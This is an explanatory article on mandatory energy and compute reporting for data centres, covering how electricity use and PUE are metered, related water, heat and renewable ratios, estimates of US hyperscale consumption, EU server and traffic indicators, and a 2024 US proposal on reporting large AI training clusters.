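# Mandatory energy and compute reporting for commercial data centres, and which facilities it covers

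## What is a data centre energy report, and what gap is it meant to fill?

In a data centre energy report, the operator of a data centre tells a public authority how much electricity the facility used over a fixed period, usually a year. The report may also cover cooling, on-site generation or the computers themselves. The operator is the person or company that runs the facility day to day, and is not necessarily its owner or the user of its computers.

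Governments have started to ask for such reports because data centres use a large and fast-growing amount of electricity that official statistics hardly show. No authority adds up the meter readings, so the following figures are all estimates. The US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres of all sizes used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and projected 325 to 580 terawatt-hours for 2028, according to New Atlas' *US data centers are burning through as much electricity as entire states*. The United Nations University put the worldwide total for 2025 at 448 terawatt-hours, according to Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead*.

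### What a data centre contains

A data centre is a building, or a dedicated space in one, that houses servers, storage and network equipment with their power and cooling. The US Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 has a similar definition, which covers both free-standing structures and facilities inside larger ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The term can therefore mean anything from a cooled room in an office block to a campus.

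A data centre's electricity use consists of the IT load, which is the power that computing, storage and network equipment draws, and overhead, which is mostly cooling but also includes backup power supplies and lighting. The IT share may be about half in a small data centre inside an office building, while Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, a 2026 report from the advocacy group ARI, puts it at 60 to 95%. The industry's usual efficiency measure, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is total facility energy divided by IT energy.

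Analysts sort facilities by who owns them and whom they serve. An enterprise data centre belongs to a company that runs it for its own computing. A colocation operator supplies space, power and cooling to tenants who own the computers. A cloud data centre holds the provider's machines, which customers use over a network. "Hyperscale" refers to size and mostly describes the sites of the big cloud and content companies, though a colocation building that serves one of them may also count. An AI cluster is a set of servers built around graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, with fast links between them so that they can work on one job. It may fill a whole building or share one with ordinary servers, so it is not strictly a type of facility.

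There is no agreed size threshold for a "hyperscale" data centre. Industry analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service reserve the term for sites above 100 megawatts, with at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet of floor space. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) uses it for sites in the tens of megawatts, and the median site in its sample has a capacity of 36 megawatts. At least half of the sites in that sample are therefore well below the analysts' 100-megawatt threshold. A law that used the term without specifying a size would leave many operators unsure whether it applied to them.

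### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a facility draws electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. Energy is the amount it draws over a period, measured in watt-hours. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, eight advanced GPUs training a large AI model for eight hours drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts and used 62 kilowatt-hours. Multiplying the median by eight hours gives a slightly higher figure, 63.4, because the draw varied during the run and its median differed from its average. A facility that draws a constant one megawatt for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8,760 megawatt-hours. One terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours.

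People often confuse power with energy. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* uses terawatts, a unit of power, in its headline where it needs terawatt-hours, a unit of energy. ITPro's *US hyperscale data centers use more energy than Denmark* contains the same error. Eighty-two terawatt-hours over a year is a steady draw of about 9.4 gigawatts, and 82 terawatts is nearly nine thousand times that.

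A site's capacity in megawatts depends on the equipment its builders install, while its energy use in megawatt-hours depends on how heavily that equipment is used. The utility learns the capacity before the site opens. A law can set its reporting threshold (the size at which a facility must start reporting) in megawatts and still require facilities to report their energy use in megawatt-hours.

### Reporting, disclosure, labels and standards

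Debates about data centre transparency often confuse reporting with disclosure, which are legally different duties. Reporting means giving information to a public authority, while disclosure means making it available to the public. Either can exist without the other. Maksimov wants Congress to make reporting compulsory across the United States, but suggests that the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, could limit disclosure by removing names and publishing only aggregates.

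Large technology companies already publish electricity figures in their sustainability documents, but most give one total for the whole company. Amazon's total, for instance, could combine its data centres with its warehouses and grocery stores. According to Maksimov, Masanet and colleagues looked at thirteen major operators of AI data centres in 2024 and found that only Meta and Apple regularly reported data centre electricity separately, and only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware.

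An efficiency label certifies that a facility has done well against a benchmark. The American label, ENERGY STAR, is voluntary and has certified nearly 300 data centres. According to the Congressional Research Service, its method effectively removes the energy used by the IT equipment and rates the building around it. A labelled site could therefore use more electricity than a town without the certificate showing it.

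A binding performance standard sets a legal minimum that a facility must meet. As of 23 January 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no binding US energy standard that applied explicitly to the operation of private data centres, although the Department of Energy has regulated one component, the computer room air conditioner, since 2012. A reporting duty is far weaker, because an operator whose cooling wastes half the electricity still complies in full if it files accurate numbers.

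### Who wants the data

Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber write that the boom in data centre construction worries policymakers, utility regulators and local communities, among others. These groups do not all need the same data, and an annual energy report would serve some of them much better than others.

Grid planners are probably the hardest to satisfy. A data centre's operator already tells the utility its peak demand when applying for a connection, but Maksimov argues that planners lack information on how the load behaves afterwards. Demand from AI training can jump or drop in under a second. In Virginia, voltage fluctuations once led 60 data centres to drop off the grid and switch to their own generators, and grid operators had to cut power plant output quickly. On 4 May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the grid, issued its highest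 level of alert over loads of this kind. A yearly total in megawatt-hours would not have warned anyone of the Virginia event, but it would help planners see how much of their booked capacity data centres use and how fast that use is growing.

Rate regulators have to decide who pays for new power plants and lines. In Virginia, according to WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia's data centers use*, companies such as Dominion Energy build more plants as the industry grows and pass the cost on to all customers. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and a dozen other states, has announced a plan that could make data centre companies pay a larger share. Regulators can't easily divide costs by use without knowing how much energy each data centre uses. Local communities decide on permits, and WVTF reports that several cities in the Hampton Roads area have already passed bans on new data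 centres or are considering them. Metered data from a comparable site nearby would be more useful to a town council than a national total.

Climate policymakers need the electricity figure to estimate emissions. It matters less directly for AI governance, where the interest is in the computing that the electricity powers. The Congressional Research Service cites an April 2025 estimate that training one large AI model took 25.3 megawatts, well over half the capacity of an average site in the Harvard-led sample. To improve grid modelling, Maksimov asks that AI data centres report training separately from inference (running a finished model for its users). A government could also use this split to find out where very large training runs take place. Annual electricity totals alone would not show this, because they don't distinguish training from other uses such as video streaming.

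### Estimating from the outside

Without reports, researchers have to estimate energy use from external data, and the Harvard-led study is the most detailed recent attempt. It appeared in *Nature Sustainability* on 16 November 2026, as Brownstein announced for Harvard in *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers*. A preprint from June sets out the method. Guidi and colleagues bought a list of 675 hyperscale sites from Baxtel, a commercial data vendor, and checked the addresses against building outlines and satellite images. They kept 403 sites, with an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts. Capacity here means the most power the whole facility can draw, including for cooling. Baxtel had this figure for 397 sites, and the researchers estimated the other six from floor area, climate and grid region.

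Multiplying 403 sites by 39.9 megawatts gives a total capacity of about 16,080 megawatts. If every site ran at its limit for all 8,760 hours of the year, together they would use about 141 terawatt-hours. They use less because designers size the electrical plant for the worst cooling conditions, add a safety margin and leave room for more computers. The researchers therefore multiply by "utilisation", which is the whole building's average draw divided by its maximum draw, not the fraction of time its computers are busy. Their central estimate of about 82 terawatt-hours, some 1.8% of US electricity consumption, implies a utilisation of 58%.

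| Share of capacity drawn | Assumption behind it | Electricity in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | Ordinary servers, in a building sized for their rated maximum power | 67.7 TWh |
| 58% | Ordinary servers, in a building sized for their measured maximum power | 81.8 TWh |
| 66.3% | Average draw of the servers, applied to the whole building | 93.5 TWh |
| 70% | More of the sites train AI models | 98.6 TWh |

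The published range of 68 to 99 terawatt-hours is just the lowest and highest values in this table. Nobody measured the share at any of the 403 sites. The 66.3% comes from assuming that servers run at full power for 48.8% of the hours and draw 34.2% of full power for the rest (0.488 + 0.512 × 0.342 = 0.663). Guidi and colleagues think this is too high for a whole building. They checked the 58% using published PUE values for different climates and got about 59%. This is only modest reassurance, because the check relies on the same kind of assumption about how ordinary servers behave.

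Each percentage point in that share changes the total by 1.4 terawatt-hours. The lowest and highest scenarios differ by about 31 terawatt-hours, more than the 22.85 that an earlier study gave for all US hyperscale sites in 2018. One year of meter readings from the 403 operators would remove the need for the assumption, which is the clearest argument for an energy report. The readings must exist, because utilities use them for billing. But federal surveys of utility sales group customers only as residential, commercial, industrial or transport, as Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* points out, and the Energy Information Administration is still designing a survey of the sector. Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026) quotes an email to the Boston radio station WBUR from Can Hankendi of Boston University,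 who had no part in the study. Hankendi seems about right in calling its assumptions "reasonable" and its results "ballpark numbers".

The estimate leaves out 272 of the 675 candidate sites, along with all smaller data centres, cryptocurrency mines, and everything that opened after April 2025. Guidi told CBS News in *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity* that more than twice as many large sites now operate. The number of American data centres is also unclear. ITPro gives about 5,000, while Connecticut Public cites a market tracker's count of 1,163 for last year. Guidi has called the estimated total a "floor". The preprint explicitly declines to call it a lower bound, because the missing sites lower the figure but the assumed share of capacity could be raising it.

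Such a figure is hard to check against other sources. In Virginia, the study's 142 sites used the equivalent of about 15% of the electricity sold in the state, while Dominion estimates that data centres bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. Grist takes the difference as a sign of an undercount, and it may well be one, but the two percentages have different denominators, cover different years and include different kinds of data centre.

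Power that a company generates on site, for example with its own gas turbines, does not pass through the utility's meter and may also be missing from the federal power plant data that the study relies on. Missing data would make the fuel mix and emissions estimates wrong. It should affect the electricity total less, because that estimate starts from how much power the building can draw from any source. Francesca Dominici, a co-author, told Connecticut Public that companies are increasingly turning to on-site generators.

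The emissions figure was unreliable in any case. It fell from about 45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the June preprint to 25.7 million in the published version by November, although the electricity estimate did not change. The preprint put the electricity's carbon intensity at 48% above the national average, while Tom's Hardware gives a figure about 10% below average for the published version. The preprint seems to have averaged over fuel-burning plants only. Multiplying its figure for the PJM grid, 536 grams per kilowatt-hour, by the 60% of PJM's power that comes from fossil fuels gives 322, very close to the published version's 325 for Virginia. Meter readings would not have revealed this problem. To calculate emissions from an energy report, an authority also has to decide which power plants to assign to each site.

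## How is a data centre's energy use measured?

An energy report starts with two annual totals: the energy that entered the facility and the part that reached the computers. Both depend on where the operator puts the meters, because some electricity turns into heat at every stage between the grid and the servers, and some goes to equipment that does no computing.

### From the grid connection to the servers

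A hypothetical data centre has 10 megawatts of installed IT power, the sum of its computing equipment's power ratings. Equipment rarely runs at its rating, so this example assumes a steady IT load of 6 megawatts. Overhead uses another 1.8 megawatts. The breakdown of that overhead is also assumed, to make the steps clear.

The utility's meter at the grid connection reads 7.8 megawatts. Transformers lower the voltage and switchgear directs the power, together losing 0.1 megawatts. Cooling, lighting and security systems use 1.2 megawatts. The remaining 6.5 megawatts go to the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics that keeps the servers running while the backup generators start. The UPS loses 0.3 megawatts converting the power and delivers 6.2 to the power distribution units (PDUs), which split it among the rows of racks and lose 0.1. The last cables and power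 strips lose another 0.1, so 6.0 megawatts reach the servers.

| Where the meter sits | Reading | What it includes | What it misses | PUE if the operator counts this as IT energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 7.8 MW | Everything the site takes from the grid, including any offices on the same supply | Power made on site, chilled water bought from outside | – |
| On-site generator output | 0 MW in normal running | Power made on site | Fuel burnt to make it | – |
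| UPS input | 6.5 MW | Servers, distribution losses, UPS losses | Cooling and lighting | 1.20 |
| UPS output | 6.2 MW | Servers, distribution losses | The above and UPS losses | 1.26 |
| PDU output | 6.1 MW | Servers, losses in the last cables | The above and losses up to the PDU output | 1.28 |
| Server inlet | 6.0 MW | Servers, including their internal fans | All overhead outside the servers | 1.30 |

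The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), in force since June 2024, sets the points where data centres in the European Union must meter their energy. Operators must measure total energy where each supply enters, ahead of the switchgear that moves the site between grid and generators, and record energy from backup generators separately. A grid meter alone would show no energy use while a site ran on diesel during a power cut. Operators measure IT energy at the UPS, or usually at the PDUs if the site has no UPS. They must keep a record of their meters and metering points for at least ten years, so an inspector could later check what a figure covered.

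The current edition of the international standard for PUE, ISO/IEC 30134-2, *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 2* (2026), requires kilowatt-hour meters in new and upgraded data centres. An older site without them may use meters that show only power in kilowatts, if they log a reading automatically at least every five minutes. Readings in kilovolt-amperes are not acceptable, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Data Centres Key Performance Indicators — Part 6* (2023), the Indian edition of the international standard on heat reuse. Such a reading is voltage multiplied by current, which overstates the energy when the two don't rise and fall together.

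### Power usage effectiveness

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses, both measured in kilowatt-hours over the same continuous twelve months. The total includes the IT energy, so PUE is always above 1. The invented site draws an average of 7.8 megawatts, of which 6 reach the servers. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it uses 7.8 × 8,760 = 68,328 megawatt-hours in total and 6 × 8,760 = 52,560 for the servers, so its PUE is 1.30.

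That figure assumes meters at the server inlets. Measuring IT energy further upstream counts more of the losses as IT energy, which lowers the PUE. ISO/IEC therefore define three categories by where the energy is measured. This site's PUE is 1.26 in category 1 (the UPS output), 1.28 in category 2 (the output of the secondary distribution equipment, in practice the PDUs) and 1.30 in category 3 (the IT equipment itself). The European counterpart, EN 50600-4-2, published by the electrotechnical standards body CENELEC as *Information technology* (2016), has the same three categories. EU filers normally use category 1, so this site would file 1.26. Measuring at the UPS input would give 1.20, but that fits none of the categories.

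A PUE is therefore incomplete without its category, and ISO/IEC require operators to state it along with the boundary of the data centre and the last day of the measuring period. They also recommend category 2 or 3 for reporting a PUE of 1.15 or less. At the invented site, a PUE of 1.15 would mean an overhead of only 0.9 megawatts. Category 1 would count more than a fifth of that overhead, the 0.2 megawatts lost between the UPS output and the servers, as computing.

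Meter error limits the precision further. The standard accepts meters of accuracy class 2, which may be wrong by about 2% under test conditions. If the two meters erred by that much in opposite directions, a true PUE of 1.30 could be measured as low as 1.25 or as high as 1.35. Small differences in the second decimal place, which operators have to report, may therefore reflect only meter error.

PUE can also rise when a data centre uses less energy to do the same work. Suppose the operator replaces old servers with efficient ones that do the same work on 5 megawatts, while overhead stays at 1.8 megawatts. Annual energy use falls by 8,760 megawatt-hours, about 13%, but PUE rises to 1.36. In practice, the rise would be smaller because the new servers would give off less heat and need somewhat less cooling.

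| Change at the invented site | IT load | Overhead | Energy in a year | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 MW | 1.8 MW | 68,328 MWh | 1.30 |
| Efficient servers do the same work | 5.0 MW | 1.8 MW | 59,568 MWh | 1.36 |
| Operator adds 1 MW of servers that sit idle | 7.0 MW | 1.8 MW | 77,088 MWh | 1.26 |
| Server fans take over 0.3 MW of work from room cooling | 6.3 MW | 1.5 MW | 68,328 MWh | 1.24 |

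The idle servers waste 8,760 megawatt-hours but improve the PUE. The fans save no energy but improve it even more, because a fan inside a server counts as IT equipment. PUE measures overhead relative to IT energy, not how much electricity a site uses or how much useful work it does with that electricity. An authority can calculate PUE from the site's total energy use and its IT energy use, but it can't calculate either total from PUE alone. ISO/IEC include both totals in the evidence that an operator must have ready where authorities require it.

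Under the standard, PUE also "shall not be used to compare different data centres", although this is a common use. The ratio varies with the weather, how busy the servers are and how much spare equipment the site keeps for emergencies, so a site in a cool climate can have a lower PUE than a better-run site in a hot one. On its website, ISO nevertheless promotes the standard as making it easier to compare facilities across organisations, but the standard's text is the better guide.

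### Water, heat and renewable energy

Three more ratios measure things that PUE leaves out. European law uses all three alongside PUE, and each has both an international and a European standard.

| Ratio | Formula | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Total energy ÷ IT energy | ISO/IEC 30134-2, EN 50600-4-2 |
| Water usage effectiveness (WUE) | (Water in − water returned) ÷ IT energy, in cubic metres per MWh | ISO/IEC 30134-9, EN 50600-4-9 |
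| Energy reuse factor (ERF) | Energy reused outside the data centre ÷ total energy | ISO/IEC 30134-6, EN 50600-4-6 |
| Renewable energy factor (REF) | Renewable energy ÷ total energy | ISO/IEC 30134-3, EN 50600-4-3 |

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) matters because many sites save electricity by evaporating water to cool their servers, so they can lower their PUE by using more water. If the invented site took in 100,000 cubic metres a year and passed on 30,000 for use elsewhere, the formula in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 9* (2022) would divide the remaining 70,000 by the site's 52,560 megawatt-hours of IT energy, giving 1.33 cubic metres per megawatt-hour. The EU version divides the full water input by the IT energy, which gives 1.90. The regulation nonetheless refers operators to the European standard for measuring that input, CENELEC's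 *Information technology* (2022), which takes its text from the international one. Anyone comparing a European WUE with one from elsewhere has to check which formula the operator used.

ISO/IEC also define categories for WUE. Category 1 ignores reuse and counts all incoming water as used, as the EU formula in effect does. Only category 3 adds the water that power plants consume to generate the site's electricity. A site with dry cooling could therefore report a WUE of almost zero in the first two categories even if its electricity came from a plant that evaporates a lot of water.

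The energy reuse factor (ERF) covers waste heat. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat, and some operators pipe it to a district heating network. The operator measures the heat at the point where another party takes it over. If the invented site delivered 13,666 megawatt-hours of heat, its ERF would be 13,666 ÷ 68,328, or 0.20. The delivery doesn't reduce the site's total energy or its PUE. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition would count heat piped to a cafeteria next door, but it excludes heat that stays inside the boundary, for instance to warm the battery room, because that saving already shows up as a lower PUE.

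Delivering heat can make PUE worse. Waste heat is often too cool for a heating network, so the operator installs a heat pump to raise its temperature. If the pump is inside the boundary, its electricity counts towards total energy. A pump that drew a constant 0.2 megawatts would raise the site's PUE from 1.30 to 1.33. ISO/IEC therefore require operators who count this electricity to report ERF alongside PUE.

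The renewable energy factor (REF) has the weakest link to what happens on site. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres — Key performance indicators — Part 3* (2016) defines it as renewable energy "owned and controlled" by the data centre, divided by its total energy. A company can own renewable energy on paper by buying certificates, which are tradable proof that a given amount of electricity came from a renewable source. The EU version counts certificates, power purchase agreements and on-site generation. If the invented site bought certificates for 68,328 megawatt-hours of solar power, its REF would be 1.0, although it would still run on whatever the grid supplied at night. REF is therefore a poor basis for estimating a site's emissions.

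### Sites that are hard to meter

On-site gas turbines cause the largest discrepancy, because a data centre that ran entirely on them would have no grid reading. Metering the generator solves this, but authorities then have to choose whether to measure the electricity it produces or the fuel it burns.

The 2026 PUE standard counts the electricity that on-site generators produce rather than the fuel they burn. If gas turbines with 40% efficiency supplied the whole example site, they would burn 170,820 megawatt-hours of gas to produce 68,328 megawatt-hours of electricity. The PUE would still be 1.30, but counting the fuel would raise it to 3.25. The European Commission's regulation counts the fuel input of cogeneration plants (which supply both electricity and useful heat) if they belong to the data centre's own system, but their electricity and heat output if they are outside it. Moving the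 boundary around the same plant could therefore more than double the reported energy. The regulation has no separate rule for turbines that make only electricity, but the natural reading of the general rule seems to be that their output is metered.

The 2021 heat-reuse standard counts natural gas as an energy input, so the invented site's ERF would drop from 0.20 to 0.08 even though it delivered the same heat. An authority can avoid most of this confusion by asking for grid purchases, on-site generation and fuel separately. The US Energy Information Administration launched voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026, and the questionnaire's topics include energy sources (EIA, 2026).

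Some operators also export electricity from turbines or batteries to the grid or to a neighbour. They may exclude these exports from the site's total only if they have metered them, which gives them a reason to install a meter.

A data centre that buys chilled water from a district network doesn't use electricity to run its own chillers, so its PUE would look excellent without a correction. The ISO/IEC standard has operators measure the heat that the water carries away and convert it into an equivalent amount of electricity. In the standard's example, a site uses 50,000 cubic metres of water a year, which enters at 15°C and leaves at 25°C. Each cubic metre absorbs 1.163 kilowatt-hours per degree, so the water removes 581,500 kilowatt-hours of heat. If the supplier uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each kilowatt-hour of cooling, the operator adds 116,300 kilowatt-hours to the site's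 total. If the supplier's ratio is unknown, the operator must assume 0.4, which doubles the addition.

Mixed-use buildings have a similar problem, since a server room in an office block may share its chillers and transformers with the offices. ISO/IEC allow the operator to report a PUE only if the meters on all shared systems can separate out the data centre's energy use. Otherwise the operator has to report it as a "mixed-use" or "partial" PUE. This is sensible for an efficiency ratio, but an authority that wants a national electricity total still needs a figure for these rooms, and a clearly labelled estimate from the operator is better than none.

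In colocation buildings, tenants often have their own meters. The operator can usually still measure total energy and UPS output without their help, which is enough for category 1. Category 3 needs readings from the tenants' racks or machines. The European Data Centre Association's *Energy Efficiency Directive* points out that operators have no access to this equipment and that EU law does not oblige tenants to share data. It makes this point about computing capacity and data traffic, where the obstacle is much more serious than for energy.

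A tenant's meter also measures a different quantity from the operator's. A tenant whose machines draw one of the invented site's six megawatts would record 8,760 megawatt-hours a year, or 11,388 with a proportional share of the overhead. Either way, the operator's total already includes that electricity, so an authority that added tenants' and operators' reports together would count it twice. The operator may not subtract corridors, meeting rooms and other areas that tenants share.

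A new site can look inefficient while its halls are only partly filled, because operators build cooling and power equipment for the full load and tenants may take years to arrive. If the invented site had only 2 megawatts of IT load and its overhead were still 1.8 megawatts, it would use 33,288 megawatt-hours a year at a PUE of 1.90. As the racks filled, the PUE would fall towards 1.30 even if the equipment became no more efficient. If a site opens in September, its first figures also cover only the cooler months. ISO/IEC call a ratio for any period other than twelve months an "interim" PUE, and it should not be compared with an annual one.

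A data centre's capacity can be measured in two ways, which give very different figures when a hall is half empty. Installed IT power covers only the machines already there, while rated IT load is the most IT load the building could power and cool. EU operators report installed IT power, averaged over the year if it changed. If they can't determine it, they may report rated IT load instead. They have to state which measure they used. The choice matters even more where a law sets its reporting threshold in units of power.

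### Annual totals and peaks

The figures so far are annual totals, which are a poor measure of the strain on the grid. The invented site uses 68,328 megawatt-hours a year if it draws a constant 7.8 megawatts. It would use the same amount if it drew 10.4 megawatts for twelve hours a day and 5.2 for the other twelve. The utility would need a third more capacity to serve the second pattern, because power lines and plants must be able to meet the highest demand, however briefly it lasts.

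Planners need to know when each site's peak occurs, as well as how large it is. Suppose two sites follow the second pattern. Together they need 20.8 megawatts if both are busy in the same twelve hours, but only 15.6 megawatts at any time if they alternate. Their annual totals and individual peaks are the same in both cases, so planners need hourly readings, or readings from the hours when the whole grid is under most strain, to distinguish them.

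Weather makes the timing worse because chillers work hardest on hot afternoons, when homes and offices also run their air conditioning. If the site's overhead rose from its average of 1.8 megawatts to 2.4 on such an afternoon, the site would draw 8.4 megawatts, and its annual PUE would still be 1.30. Averaging over the seasons is useful for an efficiency ratio, but it hides the peaks in demand that a planner most needs to see.

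The grid operator PJM recently proposed that data centres supply their own power or risk being cut off at times of peak demand, according to WVTF. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, largely rejected the proposal. To judge how much such a rule would achieve, a regulator would need to know how much power data centres draw during those peak hours and how much of it their own generators could replace.

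Reporting rules so far mostly require annual figures. The EU regulation requires data centres to report their total energy use for the calendar year and whether they help the grid by shifting their peak demand, but not how high that peak is. The survey that the Energy Information Administration proposed on 27 November 2026 would also be annual and is open for comment until 26 January 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

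Grid bodies are separately collecting information on large loads. FERC has approved a proposal requiring utilities to register customers of 50 megawatts or more, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT has sent the developers of more than 400 data centre projects a survey of over 250 questions, including some on energy and water. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects had responded by 3 December. These efforts may give planners what they need for the biggest sites, but a data centre the size of the invented site would fall below the 50-megawatt threshold.

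Many operators could report more detail with little extra work. A site that relies on kilowatt meters under the PUE standard already logs at least 105,120 readings a year, from which software can calculate hourly averages and a peak. Trellis describes an early version of PUE, "Category 0", which used the peak load at the UPS output over twelve months and is no longer in the standard. That reading left out cooling, so it would have understated the power the grid had to supply.

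The sudden power swings of AI training and disturbances like the one in Virginia would barely show in an hourly average. To study such events, engineers need recordings at intervals well below a second, taken by monitoring equipment at the grid connection.

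## How can a data centre's computing be measured and reported?

Metering the servers' electricity doesn't show how much computing they do, so an authority that wants to know has to ask for other figures. It also has to specify what it means by "compute", because people use the word for the machines, their speed and the work they have done.

### Equipment, capacity, work and purpose

Suppose a company runs 1,000 H100s, which are GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2022 for AI. The number of chips and their model name describe the company's installed equipment. Engineers measure the speed of such chips in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Each H100 can do about 10^15 (a million billion) of these a second, so the company's computing capacity is about 10^18 FLOP/s.

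Computing capacity is a maximum rate, in FLOP per second, while the work done over a period is a total, in FLOP. The two are related in the same way as power and energy. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and the figures developers have published for large training runs are often around 40% of the maximum. At that rate, 1,000 H100s, each with a maximum of about 10^15 FLOP per second, would do about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds). This total doesn't show whether the work was training or inference.

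| Quantity | Unit | Who knows it at first hand | What a colocation operator can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment installed | Chips, by model | The owner of the machines | Racks and their power supply, perhaps not the chips |
| Capacity | FLOP/s | Anyone with the list of chips and the maker's specifications | An upper limit, from the power available |
| Work done | FLOP in a period | Whoever runs the software | Energy used |
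| Purpose | Share of training and inference | Whoever runs the software | The pattern of the power draw |

A cloud provider owns its machines, so it can list them and add up their capacity. It also knows how many hours it rented out each chip. But the customer's software determines how many operations a chip does in an hour and what they are for. A colocation operator knows even less, because its tenants may keep their machines in locked racks.

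Power draw gives some clue to what the computing is for. Training alternates between bursts of calculation and pauses to save progress, while inference, according to Maksimov, draws lower and steadier power that follows the number of users over the day. An operator with fast enough meters might be able to tell the two apart in a hall with one tenant, but with dozens of tenants the patterns would blur together.

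### The European server, storage and traffic indicators

A European Commission regulation, in force since June 2024, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report annual figures for server capacity, storage capacity and data traffic, none of which are expressed in FLOP or FLOP/s.

A data centre's server capacity is the sum of its servers' scores on the Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT), a test from an industry consortium called the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation. SERT runs small programs for tasks such as compressing, encrypting and sorting data, and also tests the server's memory and storage. It compares the results with a reference machine's, so the score has no physical unit and nobody can convert it into FLOP/s.

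Operators can add up the scores that manufacturers must declare for their servers under a 2019 EU regulation on server design, so they don't have to run the SERT test themselves. If the manufacturer hasn't declared a score for a server's exact configuration, the operator may interpolate between declared scores, ask the manufacturer, or look up the CPU's part number in a table built from many SERT results. Where no recognised method exists, the operator uses the score of the most similar declared configuration.

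The SERT rating, which can be looked up by a server's CPU, is a poor measure of AI computing because SERT's programs run on the CPUs and leave the GPUs idle. A typical AI server has eight GPUs and two CPUs, and scores about as much as an ordinary server with the same two CPUs. Removing all eight GPUs would eliminate more than nine-tenths of the machine's capacity for AI work but have little effect on its score.

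The indicator can even rank two sites in the wrong order. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, so the invented data centre, with 10 megawatts of installed IT power, could run 980 of them, with 7,840 GPUs in total. It could instead run 10,000 ordinary servers with the same CPUs, rated at one kilowatt each. The ordinary site would report about ten times the server capacity, although the AI site could train a model much faster.

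The regulation accepts an "equivalent" of the SERT score, which leaves room for a test that uses GPUs, but it names no such test. The 2019 regulation exempts servers designed for deep learning from its minimum efficiency requirement, so its drafters probably knew that the SERT test did not suit these servers. Maksimov recommends two efficiency measures, IT usage effectiveness and IT work capacity, which, unlike PUE, are meant to show how well the computers use their power. But few companies have adopted them, and they also do not yet cover GPUs or tensor processing units, Google's equivalent chips.

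When reporting computing capacity, operators have to count only servers installed since the regulation came into force, as they stand on 31 December. They must also state what percentage of the computer room's floor area the figure covers. According to the European Data Centre Association's guide *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024), sites could leave the figure out of their first reports, which were for 2023, before any server was in scope. For some years, reported capacity will rise even at a site that only replaces old servers with equivalent new ones, because the old ones were never counted.

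Colocation operators can't inspect their tenants' machines, so they are permanently allowed to extrapolate from the machines that make up at least 90% of the installed IT power of their new servers. For the first two rounds of reports, they could also file an incomplete figure. The Commission suggests that operators collect the data through an anonymous internal reporting system. EUDCA objects that operators don't have to set one up and tenants don't have to answer. National laws could close that gap by requiring tenants to answer.

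A simpler measure is storage capacity, the total raw capacity that manufacturers declare for all the site's disks and solid-state drives, in petabytes (millions of gigabytes). It shows how much data the site can hold, but almost nothing about how fast the site can process it.

The traffic indicators are the site's available bandwidth in each direction, in gigabytes a second, and the data it received and sent over the year, in exabytes (billions of gigabytes). EUDCA questions their relevance to sustainability, although the directive behind the regulation requires them. They are a poor guide to AI in particular. A training text of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), at about four bytes each, comes to 60 terabytes, as much data as 15,000 people would use streaming a four-gigabyte film. The chips may then exchange data inside the building for months without adding to the traffic figures.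 The Commission leaves all three indicators out of the totals it publishes, so only the authorities can use them.

### The American proposal of 2024

The US government came closer to asking for FLOP/s in a proposed rule published on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls and surveys of the defence industry. It would have covered large computing clusters and the training of large AI models, but it never took effect.

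Under the proposal, American companies, organisations and individuals would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they planned, within the next six months, to do either of two things:

- acquire, develop or come into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations a second for AI training
- carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations

BIS would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. The rule also applied to the foreign branches of American companies, so it could have covered clusters abroad.

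BIS counted machines as one cluster if network links of more than 300 gigabits a second connected them, directly or through other machines, so a cluster was not the same as a data centre. A building with 100,000 AI chips in many small, separate groups would not have qualified, but two neighbouring buildings with fast links between them might have. Link speed matters because chips training a single model have to exchange results constantly. The executive order behind the proposal had set a lower speed of 100 gigabits a second and required all the machines to be in one data centre.

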